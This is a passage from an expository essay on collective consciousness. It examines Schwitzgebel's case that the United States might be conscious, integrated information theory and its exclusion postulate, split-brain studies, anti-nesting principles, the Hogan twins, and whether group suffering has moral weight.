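To compare the United States with a brain, Schwitzgebel first estimates how much information passes between its people. A brain has about 10¹¹ cells with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye, and much of what they see is the work of other people. If we count only one three-hundredth of that stimulation as communication, we get

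(3 × 10⁸) × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴

He accepts that the quantity of information isn't enough, since a huge download wouldn't feel anything. But the United States also pursues goals and watches for threats, such as asteroids. Its army goes around mountains. It monitors itself through the census and describes itself to other countries, and he doubts that a hamster does these things better.

### Where the argument is open to attack

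Someone who rejects materialism may still have to accept that the country has experiences. Chalmers, for instance, is a dualist who thinks that a law of nature connects experience to functional organisation. If the country is organised in the right way, that law would give it experiences.

Few people will want to reject step 2. Claiming that experience requires language would imply that dogs and babies feel nothing, and it might not even exclude the United States, which issues threats and makes promises.

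Block and John Searle would question step 3, because they think experience depends on something about our biology. Searle allows that a different physical mechanism might produce experience if it had the same causal powers as a brain. Schwitzgebel asks which powers those are, and finds that the only well-developed answers cite features like complex processing and self-monitoring, which the country also has. This is a good challenge, but one could reply that nobody knows yet which powers matter.

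Steps 2 and 3 also rest on different evidence. We credit rabbits with experience mainly because their brains are like ours. We credit the supersquids with it because they act and talk as we do, and write about their dreams without having copied the idea from us. We have neither kind of evidence for the United States. Its anatomy is nothing like a rabbit's, and when a spokesman says that the nation is grieving, the grief of individual Americans fully explains the statement.

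Schwitzgebel tries to close this gap with "squidbits", animals with detachable limbs and the intelligence of rabbits. But their resemblance to supersquids gives us a reason to include them. He could reply that the evidence in all these cases points to the same underlying features, and that the country has them. That may be true, but it is a theory about which features matter, and the alien examples don't establish it.

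The remaining objections concern step 6. Four come from other philosophers, three of them in correspondence with Schwitzgebel:

- Andy Clark has suggested that experience needs very fast, synchronised activity, which the country lacks. Schwitzgebel answers that this would exclude aliens who thought slowly, much as Block answered the objection about speed.
- Fred Dretske objected that the country's representations get their meaning from what its people think, just as a column of mercury represents temperature only because we use it that way. Schwitzgebel replies that the people are inside the country, and that meaning from within may be harmless.
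- Daniel Dennett thought that calling the country conscious would be misleading more than false, since it works so differently from a person. Schwitzgebel says that we can simply refrain from assuming that its anger feels like ours.
- Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the country may be clever mainly because its people are clever, and only slightly because of how they interact.

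Chalmers's suggestion is the most promising. If an anthead's hump contained two intelligent little people talking to each other, instead of ten million insects, most of the thinking would take place inside the two people, and the mammoth itself would plausibly feel nothing. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's visual system also does most of the processing needed to spot a snake before it passes the result to the rest of the brain. He adds that the United States has 300 million members who exchange information on a massive scale, while the mammoth has only two, who exchange little.

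His estimate of that exchange is too high, though. In another calculation, he supposes that one person in 300, or about a million people, is watching a video at a million bits per second, for a national total of 10¹² bits per second. If they are all watching the same football match, that total counts copies of a single stream, and the viewers send nothing back. Connections in a brain also carry much redundant information, but they form dense loops.

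Schwitzgebel says that he may have given a reason to believe in national consciousness, a challenge to materialists to find better criteria for consciousness, or a reason to distrust universal theories of mind. The challenge seems the most secure of the three.

### List's argument from integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is an attempt at such a criterion. According to the theory, a system's level of experience rises with a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how much its parts depend on one another. List uses a simplified definition from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Divide the system into two groups of components, A and B. Fix the present state of A, set B at random, and see how uncertain A's next state becomes:

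EI(B → A) = H(Y_A | X_A)

X_A is the present state of A, Y_A is its next state, and H measures uncertainty in bits. EI(A → B) is the same with the groups exchanged. Then look for the weakest division, which is the one that minimises

[EI(A → B) + EI(B → A)] ÷ (number of components in the smaller group)

Φ is the part in square brackets for that division.

Suppose Amy and Ben work in one office and Cara and Dev in another. Each person has a flag, and every morning they set it to match someone else's flag from the day before.

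| Who copies whom | A weakest division | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Amy and Ben copy each other, and so do Cara and Dev | Between the offices | 0 bits |
| Amy and Cara copy each other, and so do Ben and Dev | Between Amy and Cara on one side and Ben and Dev on the other | 0 bits |
| Ben copies Amy, Cara copies Ben, Dev copies Cara, Amy copies Dev | Between the offices | 2 bits |

In the second row, a lot of traffic passes between the offices, but Φ is still zero because the four people form two pairs with no communication between them. A system has a high Φ only if every way of dividing it breaks important connections.

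Some evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum has more cells than the cerebral cortex but is much less integrated, and it seems to contribute nothing to experience. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex of someone who is awake, it sets off a complex pattern of activity over a wide area. In people who have lost consciousness, the response stays local or is the same everywhere.

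List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in a group agent, and Kramer disputes all of them. The first is that large organisations consist of departments that work mostly on their own. Kramer answers that this depends on the group. The members of a football team must respond to one another constantly, and even a company has to bring its departments together for some decisions.

List's second reason is that a group's central body, such as a board of directors, would go on working fairly well if some of it behaved at random. Kramer replies that a tennis player whose doubles partner moved at random would have to play quite differently, and doubts that List is right even about boards. How much a board is affected depends on how many directors behave at random. Suppose nine directors decide by majority and each is equally likely to vote either way. Knowing how eight will vote leaves an average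 of 0.27 bits of uncertainty about the result, while knowing how only five will vote leaves 0.67 bits. The definition of Φ favours divisions into groups of similar size, so the second figure is more relevant, and a board's decisions depend on its members more than List suggests.

However, a yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit, which makes List's third reason the strongest. He says that individuals do most of a group's information processing inside their own heads. Kramer points to couples who rely on each other to remember things, and to meetings in which people build on one another's ideas. These interactions matter, but they carry little information. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech conveys about 39 bits per second, in languages as different as Japanese and English. The connections within one person's brain carry far more.

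Kramer might say that this comparison includes the wrong information, since he thinks only information relevant to the group's task should count. But Φ, as List defines it, covers all the states of the physical system, regardless of what the system is used for. Kramer is therefore proposing a change to the theory, and he needs a reason for that change other than what it implies about groups.

If he is right, group experience would be strange and intermittent. A company would have no experiences outside working hours. A platoon might see and hear through its soldiers, who report what they notice, but it would probably have no sense of touch.

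List thinks an oil company should be responsible for its spills, but that if it has little or no experience, any rights it has must serve people's interests. His argument about group experience requires only that a lot of experience be impossible without a high Φ. It doesn't require Φ to be sufficient for experience, so it isn't threatened by Aaronson's example of a system that would have a very high Φ while doing only mechanical arithmetic. Integrated information theory also has a separate rule that would exclude group experience whenever the members are more integrated than the group.

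### How the theory has fared

More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter in 2023 that called Tononi's theory pseudoscience. Many critics repeated the charge in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, and Tononi and other supporters replied in the same journal.

Also in 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a large test of integrated information theory and global workspace theory in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance on what each predicted, and other researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. Areas towards the back of the brain carried information about an image for about as long as it was visible, as integrated information theory predicted. But those areas did not stay synchronised with one another in the way the theory predicted. Global workspace theory did no better, since the burst of activity it predicted when an image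 disappeared was mostly missing.

The experiment tested where and when experience shows up in a human brain. It didn't measure Φ, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that List's argument depends on. If the theory turned out to be false, his argument would fail, but that wouldn't be a reason to think that groups have experiences. Global workspace theory would be more favorable to that idea, because a well-run meeting makes information from many sources available to everyone. List could still repeat his objection that a workspace may explain only awareness.

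### When surgeons divide a brain

Human patients provide more direct evidence on whether control can be unified when experience is not, or the reverse. The two halves of the brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues tested patients after this operation.

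In a typical experiment, the patient looks at a dot while a picture of a key flashes to the left of it. Information from that side goes to the right half of the brain, while speech usually depends on the left half. The patient says she saw nothing. But if she reaches behind a screen with her left hand, which the right half mainly controls, she picks out a key by touch.

In the late 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient two pictures at once. The left half of his brain received a picture of a chicken's claw, and the right half received a picture of a snowy scene. His right hand chose a chicken from a set of cards, and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the chicken went with the claw and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

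Sperry concluded that split-brain patients have two separate streams of experience. Yet in daily life, most of them walk, cook and hold conversations much as other people do, apart from occasional conflicts between their hands. If Sperry was right, one body can behave as a single agent nearly all the time while containing two subjects. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that such a patient may not have any whole number of minds, since the evidence for one is about as good as the evidence for two.

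Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic picture in 2017. They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery, as brain scans confirmed. Like earlier patients, they could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. But they could tell whether something had appeared anywhere in view, and they did much better than chance at reporting what and where it was. It made little difference whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in words. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided the patients' perception but not their consciousness.

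Others think the results have a simpler explanation. Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and colleagues argued in 2018 that one half of the brain can cue the other through the body. For example, if the right half moves the eyes towards an object, the left half can feel the movement and guess where the object is. Cues like these could produce unified answers without unified experience. Michael Corballis and colleagues pointed instead to deeper brain pathways that the surgeons had left intact. These might carry enough information for a patient to report that something had appeared, but not enough to compare two shapes.

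Drawing general conclusions from two people, whose brains may have adapted since surgery, is also risky. A larger group would not settle the question, because every test of these patients records what they say or do, and so measures awareness and control. Pinto's patients may have one stream of experience that combines poorly connected perceptions, or two streams that share a body and exchange cues.

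More recent research has focused on how much connection the brain needs. In 2025 Tyler Santander and colleagues compared patients whose corpus callosum had been completely or partially cut. Complete separation greatly reduced coordination between the two halves of the brain and produced the familiar symptoms. But in one patient whose surgeons had spared only about a centimetre at the back, coordination was close to normal and the symptoms were absent. A small remnant can therefore be enough to coordinate the two halves, though it still contains a great many fibres.

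Split-brain cases support List's view over Kramer's. After the corpus callosum is completely cut, the two halves of the brain still share a brainstem, a bloodstream and a pair of eyes, but it is an open question whether they share one stream of experience. Tennis doubles partners are connected only by sight and speech. If split-brain patients have two streams of experience, it is hard to see how a doubles team could have one.

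## Whether a conscious whole can have conscious parts

If a doubles team had a stream of experience, its two players would presumably still have theirs, so one conscious thing would contain two others. Many people find this absurd. An anti-nesting principle turns that reaction into a rule that a conscious whole cannot have conscious parts, either at all or under certain conditions. Nobody in this debate doubts that the members of groups are conscious, so a sound principle of this kind could show that a group is not conscious without measuring how well connected it is.

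### Putnam's bees

Hilary Putnam, one of the first functionalists, proposed in the 1960s that an organism feels pain because of how it is organised. He saw that a swarm of bees might be organised in the right way, but he thought it absurd that the swarm as a whole could feel pain. So he stipulated that no organism that can feel pain can be divided into parts that can each feel pain on their own.

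Schwitzgebel objects that Putnam's only stated reason for this stipulation was to exclude the swarm. Putnam also didn't explain why the swarm's pain would be absurd, or why bees could never evolve into a swarm that felt it. The stipulation fits badly with functionalism too, because two creatures with the same organisation could differ in whether they feel pain just because one has parts that can themselves feel pain.

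Block's counterexample uses that last point. Suppose a traveller breathes in conscious organisms far smaller than a brain cell. They settle in her brain, and for reasons of their own each takes over the work of one neuron, or part of one. Her brain sends the same signals as before, so she still winces and says that it hurts when she stubs her toe. By Putnam's rule, she has felt nothing since the organisms arrived.

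A defender of the rule could accept this and say that the traveller has become a zombie. But then she has lost all her experiences without being able to notice or report it, which is the same result that makes Chalmers's story about replacing brain cells so persuasive. Block's example is evidence against the rule that a conscious whole can never have conscious parts, but it doesn't show whether any actual group is conscious.

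### The most integrated level

Integrated information theory has a ban of its own. Without one, it would find experience almost everywhere, because nearly any system whose parts affect one another has some integrated information. Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap*, lists single neurons, the molecules inside them, the whole body, society and the galaxy. The theory's exclusion postulate removes most of these candidates. Leaving ties aside, a set of components S is conscious only if

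Φ(S) > Φ(T)

for every other set T that shares a component with S. T may be a part of S, or contain S, or overlap it only partly. So if a region of Ruth's cortex has a higher Φ than any of its neurons, than Ruth as a whole and than the village trust, that region is conscious and the others are not.

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, objected that the exclusion postulate only exchanges one set of strange results for another. Suppose every voter's brain has a Φ of 100, and a very large election, with many questions on the ballot and the right kind of organisation, has brought the electorate's Φ to 99.9. One more postal vote then raises it to 100.1. The electorate becomes conscious and every voter stops being conscious at the same moment, although nothing in the voters' heads has changed and they go on talking as before. The postulate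 also gives up the attractive idea that beings with similar behaviour, self-reports and evolutionary histories won't differ radically in whether they are conscious.

No real election is likely to come close, because very little information flows back to voters until the count is over, and systems in which information runs one way have low or zero Φ. But the theory is supposed to apply to any physical system, so a merely possible election is a fair test. The example also shows that, under the postulate, whether Ruth is conscious depends partly on things outside her. Her brain, in the same state, would have experiences if she were alone but none if she were wired into a large enough network.

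### How the theory's defenders answer

Tononi and his colleagues derive the postulate from the claim that experience is definite, which they think anyone can observe in their own. You see your whole field of view, not just the left half, and you don't see what is behind your head. They infer that the physical system underlying the experience must be definite too, and that only one of several overlapping systems can be that system.

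The inference from the observation to the postulate has a gap. Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, calls the relationship between them unclear. Mørch agrees that conscious systems can't overlap, but explains that a definite border rules out a blurred edge but doesn't rule out a second definite border inside the first. Wales, for example, is part of the United Kingdom, and both have definite borders.

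Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, also appeal to Occam's razor, the advice not to suppose that more things exist than we need. In a passage that Mørch quotes, they argue that it is simpler to accept the one maximally integrated system than many overlapping ones that would make no further difference. But simplicity is a weaker reason to reject the parts of something we already accept than to reject a separate thing. Schwitzgebel asks whether a hydrogen atom is unnecessary once we have accepted its proton and its electron.

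Another answer is to accept the strange results, as Tononi has done before. Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi counts even a flat grid of simple logic gates as conscious. In a comment in Horgan's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, the philosopher Adam Pautz suggests that we might have to accept a theory's weird predictions if it fits the data and is more elegant than its rivals. That's reasonable where the data bear on those predictions. But none of the experiments that support integrated information theory tests whether a person loses consciousness when a larger system overtakes her, and the voters' reports would be the same whether or not they lost consciousness.

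The postulate does have one real advantage. Mørch points out that other theories face a version of Peter Unger's problem of the many. A cloud without one of its droplets would still qualify as a cloud, so where we see one cloud there seem to be a great many, nearly all in the same place. Suppose, as global workspace theory holds, that a certain network in the brain is enough for experience, and that it would still be enough without any one or two of its neurons. A network of 1,000 neurons then contains

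1 + 1,000 + (1,000 × 999) ÷ 2 = 500,501

overlapping networks that each meet the condition. Either there are half a million conscious subjects behind one pair of eyes, or the theory needs some rule for choosing among them. A rule that picks the largest such network would be enough for this purpose, though, and need not say anything about groups of people.

### Kammerer's narrower principle

François Kammerer looks for a principle that excludes the United States but spares Block's traveller. Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, assumes that functional organisation normally determines what a thing experiences, and then adds an exception. Suppose a whole W has an organisation that would normally be enough for a certain conscious state. W still lacks that state if at least one of its parts plays a role that meets two conditions:

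- **A.** To play the role, the part must have conscious mental states that represent W, such as beliefs about what W is, does or should do.
- **B.** If no part played a role of that kind, W would no longer have an organisation that was enough for the conscious state.

| Case | Condition A | Condition B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antheads, whose insects know nothing of the mammoth | Not met | Not met | Can be conscious |
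| Block's traveller | Perhaps met | Not met, since ordinary neurons could do the work | Can be conscious |
| The traveller, when clever organisms make her recite a theorem she could never follow | Met | Met | Conscious, but not of any thought about the theorem |
| The United States | Met | Met | Not conscious |

As the traveller's theorem shows, the principle rules out particular conscious states, but not necessarily all of a thing's experience. It also keeps the appeal of Chalmers's suggestion that the country is clever mainly because its people are. And it avoids Schwitzgebel's reply about rabbits, because no part of a rabbit's visual system has conscious thoughts about the rabbit.

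By this principle, Ruth, Owen and Nadia's trust has no experiences, because they can't run it without thinking about it. A honeybee scout probably has no idea of the swarm as a whole, so the principle gives no reason to deny experience to a swarm, even though that was the case Putnam most wanted to exclude.

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, calls this the best defence of an anti-nesting principle he has met, but raises three concerns about it. One is that it doesn't refute his main conclusion, that some actual or easily arranged groups of people are conscious. The principle allows for such groups so long as their members don't need to think about them. The United States was only his most plausible example, and the principle may even allow for that. People who think about "the United States" may have in mind a government, a nation or a stretch of land,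 whereas Schwitzgebel means a scattered object made of residents and their computers, which perhaps hardly anyone has ever thought about.

His next concern is about the word "requires" in condition A. Leo belongs to a conscious group and looks after its video feeds from part of the Tonga Trench in the Pacific. On Monday he knows nothing about the group. On Tuesday he learns of it and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but keeps going because he doesn't want the group to lose its view. On Thursday he feels better and no longer needs that thought to keep working. If Leo's work required the thought on Wednesday, the group was blind to that part of the trench on that day only, although the feeds and everything the group did with them were the same all week.

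Kammerer could reply that Leo's mood doesn't matter because the role never requires the thought, since anyone could process the feeds without having heard of the group. Schwitzgebel expects this reply and warns that a standard this strict may be impossible to meet. Someone could imagine replacing every American with a lookalike who does the same things but, because of Kammerer's own principle, has no conscious thoughts about the country. In that case, no role in the country would strictly require such thoughts. This is a real difficulty, but it depends on a very exotic population. Unlike watching a video feed, negotiating a treaty on behalf of the United States requires ordinary people to think about the United States.

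The remaining question is whether there is any independent reason to believe the principle. Kammerer says that we should call something conscious only when the mental states of other subjects don't already explain its behaviour, because simpler explanations are better. Schwitzgebel answers that cells and molecules could in principle explain everything people do, yet we don't conclude that people have no experiences. Kammerer could limit his rule to explanations that cite other minds, but then he needs a reason for the limit. Group-level explanations are also often simpler. For example, an army lands on one beach rather than another because that beach has the clearest road to the capital, and an explanation that covered each private's motives would be far longer.

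This third concern seems the most serious. Without an independent argument, the principle describes which cases people find absurd but doesn't explain why those groups feel nothing.

### Twelve men and a sentence

So far the question has been whether a conscious whole and its conscious parts could exist together. An older puzzle is how conscious parts could produce a conscious whole at all. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James imagined twelve men who are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely they stand together and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody will be thinking of the whole sentence. James held that the same is true of feelings. If a hundred of them are put together, each stays as private as it was. If a feeling of the whole arose on that occasion, it would be a new, hundred-and-first feeling, not the sum of the others.

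The puzzle matters most to panpsychists, who believe that the basic constituents of the world, such as electrons, have some very simple form of experience. They hope to explain human experience as a combination of these simple ones. David Chalmers, who takes panpsychism seriously, calls the difficulty of explaining this the combination problem and divides it into three:

- **Subjects.** How could many small subjects make up one large one? It seems possible to imagine all the small subjects existing exactly as they do without any further subject. If so, their existence doesn't explain why there is one.
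- **Qualities.** How could a few kinds of simple experience produce all the colours, smells and moods that people know?
- **Structure.** A person's experience has a structure of its own, such as a field of view with things to the left and right. How could that come from the very different structure of particles in a brain?

The problem of subjects is the one that bears on groups, but it isn't an anti-nesting principle, because nesting could occur without combination. Someone could accept that small subjects never add up to a large one and still think that a law of nature produces a large one alongside them, as James's hundred-and-first feeling would exist alongside the other hundred.

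On the fusion view, conscious particles that come together in the right way merge into a single subject and lose their separate experiences, so there is combination but no nesting. The exclusion postulate would fit this view well, since it implies that the merger happens when the whole becomes more integrated than its parts. *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, an earlier paper by Mørch, argues that uniting the two theories would help with the combination problem, but that they conflict as they stand. Fusion is also a poor model for a village trust, since nobody thinks that Owen stops having experiences during a meeting.

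### Whether two subjects can have the same experience

In *Combining Minds* (2019), Luke Roelofs rejects the assumption that each experience belongs to only one subject. On this view, if a part of something has an experience, the whole has that very experience too, much as the noise an engine makes is also a noise the car makes. Roelofs can then agree with James that nobody in the row thinks of the sentence. The twelve men together would have twelve thoughts of single words, but no thought that connects them, because nothing in the row relates the words to one another.

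Pierfrancesco Basile thinks that two subjects can't share an experience, because how an experience feels depends on what else the subject is experiencing. Coffee tastes slightly different in Naples and in Edinburgh because everything else the drinker sees and feels affects the taste. If two subjects' experiences only partly overlapped, the coffee would taste different to each of them, so they wouldn't be sharing the taste. Roelofs answers that something can affect how an experience feels to a subject who isn't aware of it. The Edinburgh drizzle could alter the taste for both subjects, even if only one of them notices the drizzle.

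Mørch gives a different argument, building on work by Gregory Miller. It starts from David Hume's view that a subject is just a bundle of experiences, not a further thing that has them. Mørch argues that to form one subject, the experiences in a bundle must (1) all be unified with one another, in the way that everything you now see, hear and feel comes together, and (2) not be unified with any experiences outside the bundle. Let A be the smell of coffee, B the sound of rain and C a toothache.

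| Subject | A with B | A with C | B with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Unified | Unified | Unified |
| AB | Unified | Not unified | Not unified |

The two subjects can't both exist, because the smell and the toothache would then have to be both unified and not unified. The same contradiction arises for any two subjects that overlap without being identical. If the argument is right, no theory of consciousness can allow conscious wholes with conscious parts. The argument would also rule out the interpretation that split-brain patients have two partly overlapping streams of experience.

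One escape is to treat a subject as a thing distinct from its experiences, as Descartes did, since two such things could presumably have the same toothache. Mørch replies that nobody observes a subject apart from its experiences, so we should avoid positing even one, let alone several for the same experience. Another escape is to posit a second kind of unity that connects only A and B. She finds this no better, because we can't form any idea of what it would be like.

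Roelofs drops condition 2. The smell and the sound are then a subject in a minimal sense, even though they are also part of a larger one. So is half of your field of view, or your hunger together with one note of a song. Roelofs adds that such bundles aren't people and don't have minds organised enough to think, which makes the view easier to accept. Mørch replies that we can easily imagine that half a field of view is not a subject, but we can't imagine a bundle that meets both conditions without being a subject. She concludes that both conditions belong in the definition.

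That supports the definition less than she suggests. It shows that the two conditions together are enough for a subject, which Roelofs can accept. To derive the contradiction, she needs the stronger claim that nothing else is a subject, which is where they disagree. Similarly, if we define a herd as cows that graze together and with no other cows, no herd can contain a smaller herd, but only because of how we defined "herd".

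### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in British Columbia in 2006, may actually share experiences. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the structures through which most information from the senses reaches the rest of the brain. When they were small, doctors covered one twin's eyes, flashed a light at her sister and recorded responses in both brains. According to the philosopher Tom Cochrane, whose account Mørch cites, Tatiana can see through both of Krista's eyes, while Krista can see through only one of Tatiana's. Their family noticed that when Krista ate ketchup, which she likes, Tatiana tried to scrape the taste off her own tongue.

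Few people doubt that the twins are two subjects, since they have different preferences and temperaments and each talks about herself. Neither is part of the other, so this isn't a case of nesting. But if Krista's experience of tasting ketchup is also Tatiana's, then one experience can belong to two subjects. Mørch's argument would then fail, along with the most general reason for thinking that nesting is impossible.

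Cochrane, Roelofs and Barbara Montero have all taken the twins as evidence of shared experience. The alternative is that information crosses the bridge and causes a second, similar experience in the other twin, as one broadcast produces a picture on two televisions. Mørch prefers this explanation, and notes that even defenders of sharing accept that it fits what we know. The ketchup case doesn't settle which view is right. Perhaps both girls had the same taste and only one enjoyed it, or perhaps a taste that disgusts one girl is a different taste from one the other enjoys.

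Most of what we know about the twins comes from their family, journalists and documentaries, and scientists have published very little controlled testing. Better tests could show what crosses the bridge and how fast. If Tatiana's brain responded to Krista's food a moment after Krista's did, and only through areas on Tatiana's own side, it would seem more plausible that Tatiana has a copy of Krista's experience. If the same patch of tissue were crucial to both twins' responses, it would seem more plausible that they share one experience. Neither result would be conclusive, because each twin can report only what she experiences, not whether her sister is having that same experience or a separate one just like it.

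### Whose suffering counts

If a firm could suffer, it would have an interest in not suffering, and that interest might conflict with those of its staff. For example, the staff might all want to retire, while the firm would have a reason to continue if closing would distress it. Schwitzgebel says he worries about such implications and doesn't know whether a conscious nation would have rights. The members would not lose their own claims merely by being part of a conscious whole. If a person's neurons were conscious, the person and the neurons could both be in pain.

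A more alarming consequence of the exclusion postulate is that a voter who broke her leg outside the polling station during Schwitzgebel's election would scream but feel nothing. It would be hard to say what anyone owed her then beyond the care we owe anaesthetised patients, who will wake up later. Anyone who believed the theory would need to be very sure of its measurements before deciding not to help her.

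If experiences can overlap, it is less clear how to add them up. Jonathan Simon argues that overlap would give people with more neurons a higher moral status, because they would contain more minds. On the assumptions that produced 500,501 candidates from 1,000 neurons, 2,000 neurons would give 2,001,001, so a person with twice as many neurons would count morally about four times as much. Simon considers this absurd and concludes that minds don't overlap. Trenton Merricks makes a similar argument about persons. If you overlapped with a person who included some of your hair, a haircut would kill that person.

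Roelofs and Jeff Sebo suggested in 2024 that perhaps we should count experiences rather than the subjects who have them. A toothache shared by half a million overlapping subjects would then count as one toothache. This also removes most of the worry about the haircut, since no experience ends when the hair falls.

Under the proposal, it matters a great deal whether two subjects share one experience or each have a copy. Suppose a doctor has one dose of painkiller. She can spare the Hogan twins a pain of badness 5 that both would feel, or spare a stranger a pain of badness 7. If the twins would each have their own pain, treating them prevents 10 units of suffering, and they should get the dose. If they would share a single pain, treating them prevents only 5, and the stranger should get it. It seems hard on Tatiana that her pain adds nothing to the total because Krista has it too. Someone who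 finds that unfair has a reason to count subjects after all, but then needs another answer to Simon.

The same goes for a nation. If it suffers only by having its citizens' pains, adding its suffering to theirs counts the same pains twice, but if it has a pain that no citizen feels, the total should include that pain.

Critics had asked how List and Pettit could treat firms as agents in the same sense as people and still deny them equal rights. List answers that a capacity for experience may be necessary for mattering in one's own right, so he would give firms only rights that serve people or perhaps animals, such as a right to make contracts. His example is *Citizens United*, in which the US Supreme Court held in 2010 that the government may not limit what corporations spend independently on political speech. The case began with a lobby group's film attacking Hillary Clinton, and on List's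 view the group's claim to broadcast it has to rest on what the broadcast does for people.

This depends on the moral premise as well as on the facts about groups. A philosopher who thinks anything that can reason and keep commitments matters in its own right would reject that premise, and some firms can do both. But even if a firm had faint experiences, very little would follow about whether it should be allowed to buy political advertising. Mice almost certainly feel pain, and although that gives us a reason not to hurt them, it doesn't give us a reason to grant them political rights.
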